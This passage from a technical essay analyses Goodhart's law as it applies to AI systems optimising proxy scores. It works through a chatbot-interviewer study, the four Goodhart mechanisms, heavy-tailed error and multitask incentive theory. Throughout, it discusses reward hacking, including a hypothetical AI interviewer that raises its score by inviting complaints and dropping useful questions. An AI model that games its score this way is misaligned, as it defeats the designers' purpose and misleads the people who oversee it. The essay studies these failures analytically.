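| Emotion | Size of the sentiment score, whether positive or negative | Rant or gush |
| Specificity | How many of three details appear (an entity, a time, a place), divided by 3 | Mention a day and a building that don't matter |

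The sentiment score comes from VADER, a program that adds up ratings of individual words. Because positive and negative words can cancel out, someone who carefully weighs good experiences against bad ones may score close to zero. GPT-4o checks only whether each kind of specific detail is present, not whether the details help to explain anything.

Tang and Shang set the limits on length and pronouns from 467 answers that an earlier chatbot, TigerGPT, had collected in 96 conversations. Longer answers contained more first-person pronouns (the correlation was 0.86), so they gave length and pronouns lower weights to avoid counting the same thing twice. Emotion got the largest weight because they considered it central to engagement and it varied well across answers.

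The definitions put a low price on facts. Consider an invented answer: "On Monday evenings the chemistry building closes its north doors at six, so students in the seven o'clock lab wait outside until a porter walks over from the library." It has 29 words, all three kinds of detail and no first-person pronoun. If VADER rates it as neutral, the arithmetic is:

Q = 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.45

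Now suppose someone says at similar length that they hate everything, feel miserable and find their whole experience horrible. They use "I", "me" or "my" at least three times but, unlike the person who mentioned the locked doors, give no specifics that the university could act on. Length and self-disclosure earn 0.40, and emotion earns up to 0.35, so the score can approach 0.75. AURA classes any score of 0.60 or more as high engagement.

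Specificity also had very little influence on the scores. In the TigerGPT data, 88.7% of answers contained none of the three details, and only 0.2% contained all of them. Specificity had a stated weight of 25% but contributed only about 3% of the average score (roughly 0.011 of 0.328, calculated from the published percentages).

After each answer, AURA chooses one of five moves. It can ask for a specific example, ask for elaboration, introduce a new topic, make a validating remark such as thanking the person for sharing, or give a brief prompt to continue. Its reward is the change in Q from the previous answer. It keeps a table of how much each move is likely to raise Q, given the current score and, at low and high scores, whether the score is rising. After each reward, AURA shifts the relevant estimate 30% of the way towards it. The table resets for each new person.

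The starting estimates come from the TigerGPT conversations, and some are shaky. For people whose answers scored low and weren't improving, a brief prompt to continue started with an expected gain of 0.476, based on a single exchange, while a request for specifics started at 0.288, based on 112. Each estimate multiplies the chance of an improvement by the average size of an improvement. A move that often fails therefore gets a lower estimate, but a large drop in the score counts the same as no change.

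To test AURA, Tang and Shang ran 80 conversations of 15 exchanges each, split evenly among four conditions. GPT-4o-mini simulated the users, playing four kinds of student, such as a psychology junior and a computer science sophomore. In the baseline condition, the chatbot picked its moves at random in the proportions TigerGPT had used. The other three conditions used AURA with different exploration rates, which set how often it tried a random move instead of the one with the highest estimate.

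With 30% exploration, Q rose by 0.070 between the first and last answers, while in the baseline it fell by 0.006. The difference of 0.076 had an uncorrected p-value of 0.044, but a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons against the baseline would require a value below about 0.017. With 15% exploration, the average advantage over the baseline was larger, at 0.093, but the results varied more (p = 0.078). When exploration fell from 40% to 5% during the conversation, the advantage was 0.040 (p = 0.345).

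The larger difficulty is that Tang and Shang's main outcome, the last Q score minus the first, equals the total reward that AURA collected. AURA's reward is the change in Q from one answer to the next, and those changes add up to the same difference. The experiment provides some evidence that AURA can raise its score, but it doesn't establish that the answers contained better information or that AURA gamed the score.

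A rise of 0.076 could have several causes. One more first-person pronoun in the last answer adds at most 0.067, 11 more words add at most 0.076, and one more kind of specific detail adds 0.083. Tang and Shang report only the combined score for each condition, so readers can't tell which of the four features rose.

With 30% exploration, requests for specifics fell from 58.5% of AURA's moves to 22.2%, a drop of 62% (the abstract gives 63%). Validating remarks rose about tenfold, from 0.8% to 7.9%. On its face, this looks like the interviewer's shift from good questions to sympathetic prompts.

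Random exploration probably explains nearly all of the rise in validating remarks, although Tang and Shang argue that it can't explain the changes in behaviour. An agent that chooses at random among five moves 30% of the time will use each one in about 6% of exchanges by chance alone. The other versions fit the same pattern. Chance would produce validating remarks in 3% of exchanges with 15% exploration and in about 4% with the declining rate, and the observed figures were 2.9% and 3.8%.

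Requests for specifics fell by a similar amount in all three versions, and chance doesn't explain the fall. AURA mostly replaced them with requests to elaborate. Tang and Shang attribute how often it chose elaboration to the starting estimates rather than to learning during the conversation.

Asking for specifics less often may also have lost little information. TigerGPT had used such requests in 62.3% of its questions, and few answers contained any specifics. The category was also broad enough to include asking students how satisfied they are with their academic program and why. Tang and Shang saw TigerGPT's heavy use of these questions as a fault that could tire people, and they may be right.

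Simulated students are a poor test of that theory because they stayed for all 15 exchanges, whereas a real student who got tired of being thanked for sharing could leave. Real people's conversations with TigerGPT had a median length of 2.5 exchanges, and 29% ended after the first. Tang and Shang acknowledge that AURA needs testing with human participants and that their measures of language don't cover trust or comfort.

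## The four Goodhart mechanisms in a composite score

The interviewer can raise its score by merging questions, by inviting complaints, or by testing hundreds of drafts and keeping one that scores well by luck. These break the link between score and purpose in different ways, so a fix for one may do nothing about another. Garrabrant listed four such mechanisms in 2017, and a year later Manheim and Garrabrant defined them more carefully as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Their models use a single measure, and they note only in a footnote that several measures follow similar dynamics. But combining signals affects each mechanism differently, and it helps in the regressional case.

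### Regressional Goodhart

Suppose each draft question list has a true quality, and its score equals that quality plus an error. A list with a very high score probably has both high quality and a large error in its favour. An agent that picks the highest-scoring list therefore selects for error as well as quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the simplest Goodhart effect and the most fundamental, because no inexact measure can avoid it.

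Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for its size. If purpose P and error E are independent and normally distributed, with means μP and μE, then at a score of s:

expected purpose = μP + (s − μP − μE) × Var(P) ÷ (Var(P) + Var(E))

If purpose and error both have mean 0 and variance 1, a list that scores 3 has an expected purpose of 1.5, so half of its apparent advantage is error.

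The benefit of a composite score is that averaging signals shrinks the error. If three signals each equal the purpose plus an independent error of variance 1, their mean has an error variance of 1/3, and the expected purpose at a score of 3 is 3 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 2.25. The benefit is smaller if the errors are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of the mean is 2/3 and the expected purpose is 1.8.

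But a score of 3 is rarer for the composites because their scores vary less. A fairer comparison uses equal search effort, for example when the agent picks the best of 100 drafts.

| Proxy | Expected purpose at a score of 3 | Correlation with purpose | Expected purpose of the best of 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1.5 | 0.71 | 1.77 |
| Mean of three, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.77 | 1.94 |
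| Mean of three, independent errors | 2.25 | 0.87 | 2.17 |

An agent that could see the purpose directly would get 2.51. The company could bring the composite arbitrarily close to that by adding more signals with independent errors. If the errors correlate at 0.5, every signal shares half of the error variance, which averaging can't remove. A score of 3 then implies a purpose of at most 2, however many signals the company adds. Unequal weights matter much less. With independent errors, changing from equal weights to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 lowers the purpose implied by a score of 3 only from 2.25 to 2.17.

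The interviewer's errors are probably correlated, since a sympathetic tone can keep people on the line and also get them talking. The model also makes the composite look better than it is by treating each signal as a direct measure of the purpose, even though speed is hardly one.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) points out that picking the best of N candidates raises the proxy roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N), and that the real share of the gain stays fixed at the squared correlation between proxy and purpose, however large N is. By that approximation, an agent that has tried 100 drafts would need 100 million to double its gain, and the error would double along with the real improvement.

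*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for the error. The discount corrects the company's expectations, but it can change the ranking only if the error variance differs between lists. Suppose one list scores 3 after 50 calls, with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.5 after 200 calls, with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected purposes are 1.5 and 2, so the second list is the better choice despite its lower score. The discount works when the error comes from chance differences between customers. If a list draws long, empty answers from everyone, making more calls only gives a more precise measurement of the misleading score.

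Gao and colleagues optimised language models against reward models, which predict the answers people prefer, and used one large reward model in place of human judges. As the scores from the smaller reward models climbed, the score from the large one rose and then fell. Regressional error of this kind can't explain the fall on its own, because it would only make the true gain smaller than the gain in the score. They concluded that either the errors broke the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

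### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches designs so unlike ordinary ones that the relationship between score and purpose no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can happen. In *model insufficiency*, the designer fits too simple a relationship to data from too narrow a range. Suppose the company has only seen answers of 20 to 45 words, and in that range longer answers contained more reasons. If customers usually give their reason in the first 40 words and then repeat themselves, a straight line fits the old data well but badly overrates a 60-word answer.

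In a *change in regime*, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes beyond some point, as with an instrument that reads too low in winds above its design tolerance. Every list the company had tried before G asked customers directly why they left, and among those lists, shorter ones did better. Without that question, a shorter call no longer means a more efficient interview.

Combining signals makes such a change harder to spot. Ordinary lists that score high on richness tend to score low on speed, so the company may have seen 0.80 on each signal but never on both at once. An analyst who checks each signal against its usual range could miss that the combination is new.

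*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a general model, where an agent with limited capabilities can improve on the status quo by maximising a proxy, but a sufficiently capable agent produces a worse outcome than the status quo.

### Heavy tails and the benign case

The result of extreme selection depends on whether a very high score is more likely to come from a very good design or a very large error. That depends on the tails of the distributions of design quality and error, meaning how fast the probability shrinks as values get larger. It shrinks very fast in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so an enormous value occasionally appears.

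*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result for each case, assuming that the error is independent of the purpose and that the purpose has a finite mean. If the error has a heavy tail and the purpose has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected purpose returns to its average among designs picked at random as the required score rises without limit. If the error's tail is light enough and the purpose has no upper limit, the expected purpose instead grows without limit as the required score rises.

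Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, sort the possible outcomes into regimes, drawing on earlier proofs for particular distributions. The cases in the table come from El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. All but the last case assume independent errors.

| Regime | Purpose as the agent selects harder | A case where it occurs |
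|---|---|---|
| Benign | Keeps rising | Purpose and error both follow power laws, and the purpose has the heavier tail |
| Weak | Levels off | Purpose lies between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential |
| Strong | Rises, then falls | Purpose lies between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law |
| Catastrophic | Falls without limit | The error has its heaviest tail where the purpose is worst |

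The names vary between papers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "benign" for cases where the proxy's correlation with the purpose fades among the top scorers while the purpose keeps rising. It shows that this happens when purpose and error are jointly normal and the purpose varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. In the earlier example with one signal and unit variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all drafts but only about 0.30 among the top 1%, though the agent still does better by choosing from that 1%.

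A high correlation among ordinary designs is therefore a poor guide to how hard an agent can safely optimise. Suppose the company measures a correlation of 0.99 between score and purpose. The safe limit also depends on how purpose and error are distributed, which the 0.99 doesn't show. If both are normally distributed, then by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb an agent can select roughly the top one in 50 billion designs before the correlation among the selected designs weakens much. If the purpose is bounded and the error follows a power law, they warn that choosing even the top 14% could be too selective.

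Combining signals gives little protection against heavy tails. When one component of a sum has a heavy-tailed error, the very highest totals come mostly from that component. With a smaller weight, the agent has to search harder before this happens, but the tail is still heavy.

Heavy tails alone don't explain design G, however. With independent errors, the worst outcome in the limit is an average draft. If a typical draft yields 40 usable reasons per 100 invited, independent errors could explain a winner that yields 40, but G yields 15. An agent does reliably worse than a random pick only if the errors depend on the purpose. Vague prompts create such errors because dropping the specific questions raises the score and lowers the yield.

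Dependence between purpose and error can cause trouble even when the error has no systematic bias. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, purpose is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The error averages zero at every level of purpose, but it varies only for middling designs, those with a purpose between −1 and 1. Very high scores therefore nearly always come from middling designs with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say the expected purpose approaches 0 as the score rises, but it approaches 1, because the middling designs with the highest purpose need the smallest errors to reach a given score. With either limit, the expected purpose stays modest however high the score gets.

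Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a worse case, where large errors are more likely when the purpose is low. Strong selection then pushes the expected purpose to its minimum. In their example, the expected purpose falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest.

Maier and colleagues argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the proxy leaves so much unconstrained. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, since nobody can write down the true goal. The company is in a somewhat better position because it can count usable reasons in the designs it has tried and see a downturn once one begins, though those counts don't cover designs the agent hasn't reached.

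The few measurements available don't support heavy tails as the default. Kwa and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 pieces of text from a language model, and the rewards looked roughly normal. Scores for random text were harder to classify. Light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the researchers examined only two reward models. They think that dependence between error and purpose explains the downturn Gao and colleagues observed. If so, the dependent case would match design G more closely than any of the independent cases.

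### What a cap changes

The interviewer's score can't exceed 1, so strictly speaking it has no heavy upper tail. Kwa and colleagues say this is true of any bounded score, but they treat a bounded score as effectively heavy-tailed if it can reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it within its range.

The company caps richness only after averaging, so one very long answer can raise the score. Suppose 199 answers average 36 words, and one customer delivers a 3,000-word speech. The average rises to about 51 words, which adds 0.07 to S. If the company instead counted at most 60 words of each answer, the speech would have almost no effect.

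Kwa and colleagues find the same distinction in training. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a heavy-tailed reward, a model can raise its average reward by 10 by producing an output with a reward of about 10,000 once in 1,000 times. Such outputs weren't especially rare already, so producing them slightly more often adds little to the penalty. Limiting the reward for each output prevents this. If developers limit only the average reward, the near-optimal policies stay close to the starting model and are about as useful as it was.

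Limits discard useful information when the large values are real. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise a related worry, which they call speculative. If a score has an upper limit but the purpose has no lower one, the error (the score minus the purpose) can still be enormous. A cap on S limits how much the interviewer can gain, but not the harm from something the score omits. Neither kind of cap would stop G, whose answers average 48 words without relying on exceptionally long speeches.

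### Causal Goodhart

Customers who are interested in the interview tend to give long answers and usable reasons. The two go together only because interest causes both, so making an answer longer doesn't make the customer more interested or add usable reasons.

Selecting long answers has a different effect from intervening to make answers longer. In a hypothetical example, half the customers are interested, speak 50 words per answer and give a usable reason 80% of the time. The other half speak 20 words per answer and give a usable reason 20% of the time. If an analyst selects the long answers, 80% of them contain a usable reason. If the interviewer instead gets everyone to speak 50 words per answer without changing their interest, the average length rises from 35 words to 50, but the share of answers with a usable reason stays at 50%.

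Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of intervention, and the interviewer could make any of them:

- It could act on the *shared cause*, perhaps by promising customers that the company will fix what they complain about. Interest rises, and so do length and reasons. But once everyone is equally interested, the remaining differences in length mostly reflect how talkative people are, so length becomes a poor guide to further improvement.
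- It could act on an *intermediary*. Suppose a customer with a real grievance tells the story of what went wrong, and the story makes the answer long. An interviewer that asks everybody for a story will also get long ones from people who have no grievance.
- It could *manipulate the metric*, for instance by merging two questions into one.

None of these requires a mistake about the causes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a developer who uses a correct model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind.

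The diagram draws a sharper contrast than real interviews do. In Barari and colleagues' survey, requests to elaborate brought more explanations, so a good follow-up question can make an answer longer and add reasons to it. Whether an intervention works depends on what the interviewer asks for, but the word count is the same either way.

A composite score is weaker evidence of interest when the interviewer influences its signals directly. In calls that nobody has tried to influence, completion and richness support each other when they rise together, because greater interest would explain both. But if the interviewer has found a tone that raises both, the joint rise shows only that the tone affects them.

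### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose goals differ from the designer's causes the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant split it into *adversarial misalignment*, where the agent acts knowing which measure the designer will select on, and *cobra effects*, where the designer's incentive gives the agent a reason to exploit the measure. The second name comes from a possibly untrue story about British authorities in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them.

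As an example of misalignment, suppose an outside vendor writes question lists, and the company keeps those with the highest S. The vendor wants its lists to promote an upgrade. It notices that a sympathetic tone raises S, so it puts the promotion only in sympathetic lists. The promotion doesn't affect S, but the company will favour the lists that contain it. An example of a cobra effect would be if the company paid customers by the word and they padded their answers.

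It is less clear whether the interviewer itself counts as an adversary. Misalignment in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense requires an agent that knows how the designer will choose, and an interviewer that only compares scores lacks that knowledge. Their model of a cobra effect requires only that the designer adds the measure to the agent's goal and the agent raises it through a cause the designer had ignored or thought constant. An agent with no intent to deceive and no goal other than S fits that description.

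The label also depends on whether the company regards the interviewer as a separate agent or as its own tool. Manheim and Garrabrant make this point about a teacher who changes test scores. If the teacher uses the scores to improve learning, changing them is metric manipulation, a causal effect. If the teacher works for someone else who uses the scores, changing them is adversarial. The adversarial category describes who is acting, whereas the other three describe how the relationship between metric and goal fails, so an adversarial case usually involves at least one of them.

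A composite score protects against exploitation only when an agent has to fake several signals at once and at least one is hard to fake. Fixed weights undermine this protection because an easy gain on one signal makes up for a shortfall on another.

### Telling the variants apart

Two common warning signs can show that a proxy is failing, but not why. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window, and treats a drift towards zero or below as a sign of gaming. But correlation also fades in the benign case, so a fall towards zero can be a false alarm. *PROXIMA* (2026) looks for proxies that correlate well with the outcome overall but mislead within particular groups of users. The company, for example, might compare customers who left after a month with those who had stayed for years.

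*Better Call Reward* also proposes a better measure, the *regret gap*. It assumes the first tenth of training is healthy and uses it to estimate how much the proxy rises for each unit of true reward, then checks whether the proxy later rises faster than that. If regressional error takes the same share of every gain, the gap should stay near zero. A growing gap points to one of the other mechanisms, and telling those apart requires experiments. All of these tests require someone to count usable reasons in a sample of transcripts.

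| Variant | What to compare | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The gain the score predicts, and the gain in usable reasons among new customers | Reasons rise with the score, by a steady fraction of the prediction |
| Extremal | Designs inside and outside the range of signals, and of combinations, seen before | The relationship holds inside the range and bends or reverses outside it |
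| Causal | Answers that are naturally long, and answers the interviewer lengthens for a random half of customers | Only the naturally long answers contain more reasons |
| Adversarial | The same task with and without a reward tied to the score, assigned at random | Reasons at a given score drop only when someone gains from the score |

On these tests, G shows more than one mechanism. From A to B, S rose by 0.085 and usable reasons rose by 6. At that rate, G's S of 0.875 would correspond to about 62 usable reasons per 100 invited. Regressional error could explain why G fell short of 62 but not, except by a very unlikely draw, why usable reasons fell from 48 to 15 while S rose.

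G also lies outside the range of earlier lists, because none scored so high on richness and speed together and none had dropped the specific questions. The causal failure is that G raised the word count with sympathy and with broad prompts that happen to suit a per-answer average.

The company could separate these two effects with an experiment that adds the sympathetic remarks to B for a random half of customers, and a direct question about what went wrong to G for another random half. If the remarks lengthen B's answers without adding reasons, lengthening is a causal failure even under familiar conditions. If the direct question restores most of G's lost reasons, most of the damage came from leaving that question out. The company would have to read the transcripts to find out, because the extra question adds perhaps half a minute and the call log would show little difference between the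 two versions of G.

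## Why qualities left out of the score decline

When a customer tells the interviewer "it kept failing," the natural next question is which part failed. Asking takes about 20 seconds, which lowers S by 0.0044 through the speed term. An answer of average length changes nothing else in the score. That answer may contain the only usable reason in the call, but S has no term for usable reasons, so an interviewer that maximises S skips the question.

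The interviewer gets fewer usable reasons because getting them takes time that it can better use to raise its score. Any quality left out of the score can decline in the same way if maintaining it takes effort, time or attention that the agent could instead use to raise a scored signal.

### Multitask incentives

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained this for employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the skills on the tests, and preferred a fixed wage.

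In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides effort among several tasks. The effort has a cost to the agent and benefits an employer, who sees only signals, each equal to the effort on a task plus random error. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a weighted sum of the signals. The agent chooses the effort that maximises pay minus cost, and the employer chooses the weights knowing how the agent will respond.

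Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. The best rate of pay for it is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task's marginal cost to the agent rises with effort on that task, and C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate further if the agent dislikes risk (r) and the signal is noisy (σ²).

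With a perfectly accurate signal, the denominator is 1. If effort on either task is worth 1 per unit, and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other, the best rate of pay for measured work is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the unmeasured work is worth 3 per unit, the best rate is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the employer should penalise the measured work even though it is useful. An agent who can easily do badly on the measured task would exploit a negative rate, in which case the employer may do best to pay nothing for that task.

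These figures assume that the tasks are substitutes, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines as tasks where effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on another. If effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other, the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding the measured task increases effort on both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result about a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. Time spent on one task reduces the time left for the other. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all effort into punctuality, so a fixed wage is best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

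The proof assumes that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the homeowner asks. This isn't true of an agent that only maximizes S, which would have no reason to prefer good questions if every design earned the same score. The result applies better to an interviewer built on a language model that already asks sensible questions before anyone scores it. It could be better not to train that interviewer on S.

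An employer can also encourage an unmeasured task by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. If the company removed the speed term from S, asking which part failed would no longer lower the interviewer's score by 0.0044, but it wouldn't raise the score either. Another remedy, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The company could score one agent on how many customers it books for a call and have a second agent, which isn't scored on bookings, ask the questions.

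Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studies contracts that pay for something other than the employer's objective. Such contracts generally don't produce the best possible effort, even from an agent who is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the agent in Baker's model as putting effort into the wrong situations. Extra words from a customer who left because of a fault may be informative, while extra words from one who moved abroad probably aren't. Both add equally to S, so the interviewer will seek extra words wherever they are easiest to get.

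Some business practices fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentives on sales or profit. They argue that a manager with a strong sales incentive would neglect the long-term value of a store that belongs to someone else. Franchisees and managers may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Prendergast (1999), reviewing research on incentives, predicts that employers will typically not use explicit performance contracts for complex jobs.

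In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concludes that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives for their own staff, and sometimes performance pay altogether. His example is Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. They went further than the teacher who drills for the test, because they raised the measure without doing the work it was meant to measure.

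### What happens under full optimisation

An employee gets tired and may care about the job. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace the employee with an agent that pursues its stated objective as far as the world allows. Their model has four parts:

- The state of the world is a list of L *attributes*. The designer values all of them, and total value U rises whenever any attribute rises.
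- A *constraint*, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so each one uses up some of the available room.
- Each attribute has a *floor*, the lowest value it can take.
- The agent receives a *proxy* that depends on only J of the attributes, with J less than L. It moves through possible states until the proxy gets as close as it can to its maximum.

Under Theorem 1, if the state settles and the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, then every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute settled above its floor. The agent could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then go up, so the state had not settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the result isn't surprising and that the final state may not be bad.

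The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a start with high diversity and well-being but give no figures, so this example assumes a start of (1, 1, 7, 7) and a floor of zero for every attribute. The table shows what happens if the agent raises the first two attributes together, lowers the other two together and uses all the available room.

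| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value rises at first because revenue and engagement quality are scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value gained from raising it slightly, divided by the room this uses. Here it equals 1/(2s), where s is the attribute's level. At the start, the same amount of room yields seven times as much revenue as diversity. Total value peaks when all four sensitivities are equal, and each trade after that lowers it. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 but lowers diversity and well-being by one point each.

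The early gain isn't guaranteed. The agent could let diversity and well-being collapse before it raised anything else, and still reach the same end.

If the designer adds diversity to the proxy, the agent ends with 5.77 on each of the three attributes and zero well-being. Total value is 17.3, less than the best possible 20 but more than the 16 at the start. An incomplete proxy can therefore leave the designer better off even after full optimisation. This conclusion assumes that the sum is the right measure of value. A designer who thinks high revenue can't make up for a complete loss of well-being would not see the final state as an improvement.

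### When losses have no limit

With floors at zero, even a proxy that measures only revenue would end with a total value of 10. Theorem 2 concerns whether the loss can become arbitrarily large. It requires that, for every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is *compact*. A compact set is closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

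If that condition holds, then for any level u and any continuous, increasing proxy that leaves something out, optimisation takes total value to u or lower when at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The theorem also shows that the condition is necessary. Without it, some incomplete proxy lets an agent optimise fully while total value keeps returning to a fixed level or higher.

The forward proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that one of the possible states worth at least u has the highest proxy. If the floor allows it, the agent can then lower an omitted attribute a little and raise one in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. An agent that keeps raising the proxy will eventually exceed the proxy of every state worth at least u.

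The feed can't show an unlimited loss, because squares rise with an attribute only when it is above zero, but a smaller invented example can. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, total value is x + y, and the constraint is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. Total value is highest at (0, 0). An agent that maximises x alone will always lower y further for a tiny gain in x, even though x can never rise above about 0.69. If y has a floor of −10, total value ends near −9.3, and with a floor of −100 it ends near −99.3.

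If the constraint is instead x + y ≤ 0, the agent gains a full point of x for each point of y it gives up. Total value ends at 0 however low the floor is, and the designer loses nothing. The possible states with a total value of at least −1 form an unbounded strip, so the theorem doesn't apply. An unlimited loss requires both trades that keep getting worse and an omitted attribute that can fall a very long way.

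### When omitted qualities hold up

The number of usable reasons can't fall below zero, and Design G never got that low. Even with two vague prompts, 15 of every 100 people invited gave a usable reason, presumably because some customers volunteer one whatever the interviewer asks. An omitted quality of this kind falls only to the level that occurs without effort. Other qualities the score leaves out may have no such limit. For example, if the interviewer found that promising refunds kept customers talking, the cost to the company could keep growing.

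Design A may also have been well inside what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the constraint, in which case moving to B could improve the signals and also serve the purpose better.

The signals can also depend on an omitted quality, which protects that quality, but only up to the level the signals require. Both theorems rely on the agent being able to raise the proxy further whenever it lowers an omitted attribute. Suppose instead that customers finish calls only if they trust the caller, and that completion and trust each run from 0 to 10. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, and completion can't be more than twice trust. If the company values both equally, the best state has about 7.1 of each. An interviewer rewarded only for completion would raise it to 8.9 and let trust fall to 4.5, but no lower, because losing more trust would reduce completion.

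In Barari and colleagues' survey, requests to elaborate brought answers that were both longer and more substantive. But once an interviewer finds an easier way to get words, as G did, length comes at the expense of substance.

### Wang and Huang's distortion result

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument directly to AI agents and claim that reward hacking is a structural inevitability. They start from five axioms:

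- Good work has several qualities.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work has qualities.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are finite.
- Combining tools creates new qualities to get right.

The main result needs only the first four, together with an assumption about how the agent behaves. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. The designer gives quality i a weight wᵢ. The agent behaves as if it gave

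- each measured quality a weight of λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- each unmeasured quality a weight of (1 − λ)wᵢ

where rᵢ is the reward for a measured quality. The *alignment gap* λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent rather than the designer's own goals, which the agent has partly taken on.

Wang and Huang's main proposition is that no unmeasured quality gets more effort than it would under the best allocation. If every quality gets some effort under both allocations, each unmeasured one gets strictly less. The agent multiplies the designer's weight on every unmeasured quality by 1 − λ. It multiplies the weights on measured qualities by a larger factor, because the reward adds to them. Total effort is fixed, so measured qualities gain effort at the expense of unmeasured ones.

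To predict which qualities will suffer, Wang and Huang define a *distortion index*, the agent's weight on a quality divided by the designer's:

Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a measured quality, and Dᵢ = 1 − λ for an unmeasured one

Their Corollary 1 states that a measured quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if its index is below 1. A small example shows that this is wrong. Take two equally valued qualities, with w = 1 for each, where effort e produces 2√e of either quality. The evaluation measures only the first, with a reward weight of 0.8, and the alignment gap is 0.5. The agent's weights are

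- measured: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9
- unmeasured: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

With this production function, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights. The measured quality therefore gets 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.25), or 76% of the effort, although its best share is 50%. Corollary 1 predicts that the measured quality will get too little effort, because its index is 0.9.

An index matters only in relation to the others, so comparing it with 1 is a mistake. If the agent multiplied all its weights by ten, both indices would be ten times higher, but it would divide its effort exactly as before. The correct threshold is the marginal value of effort at the agent's allocation, using the agent's weights, divided by the marginal value at the best allocation, using the designer's. In the example, this is √(1.06 ÷ 2), or about 0.73, which lies between the measured quality's index of 0.9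 and the unmeasured quality's 0.5.

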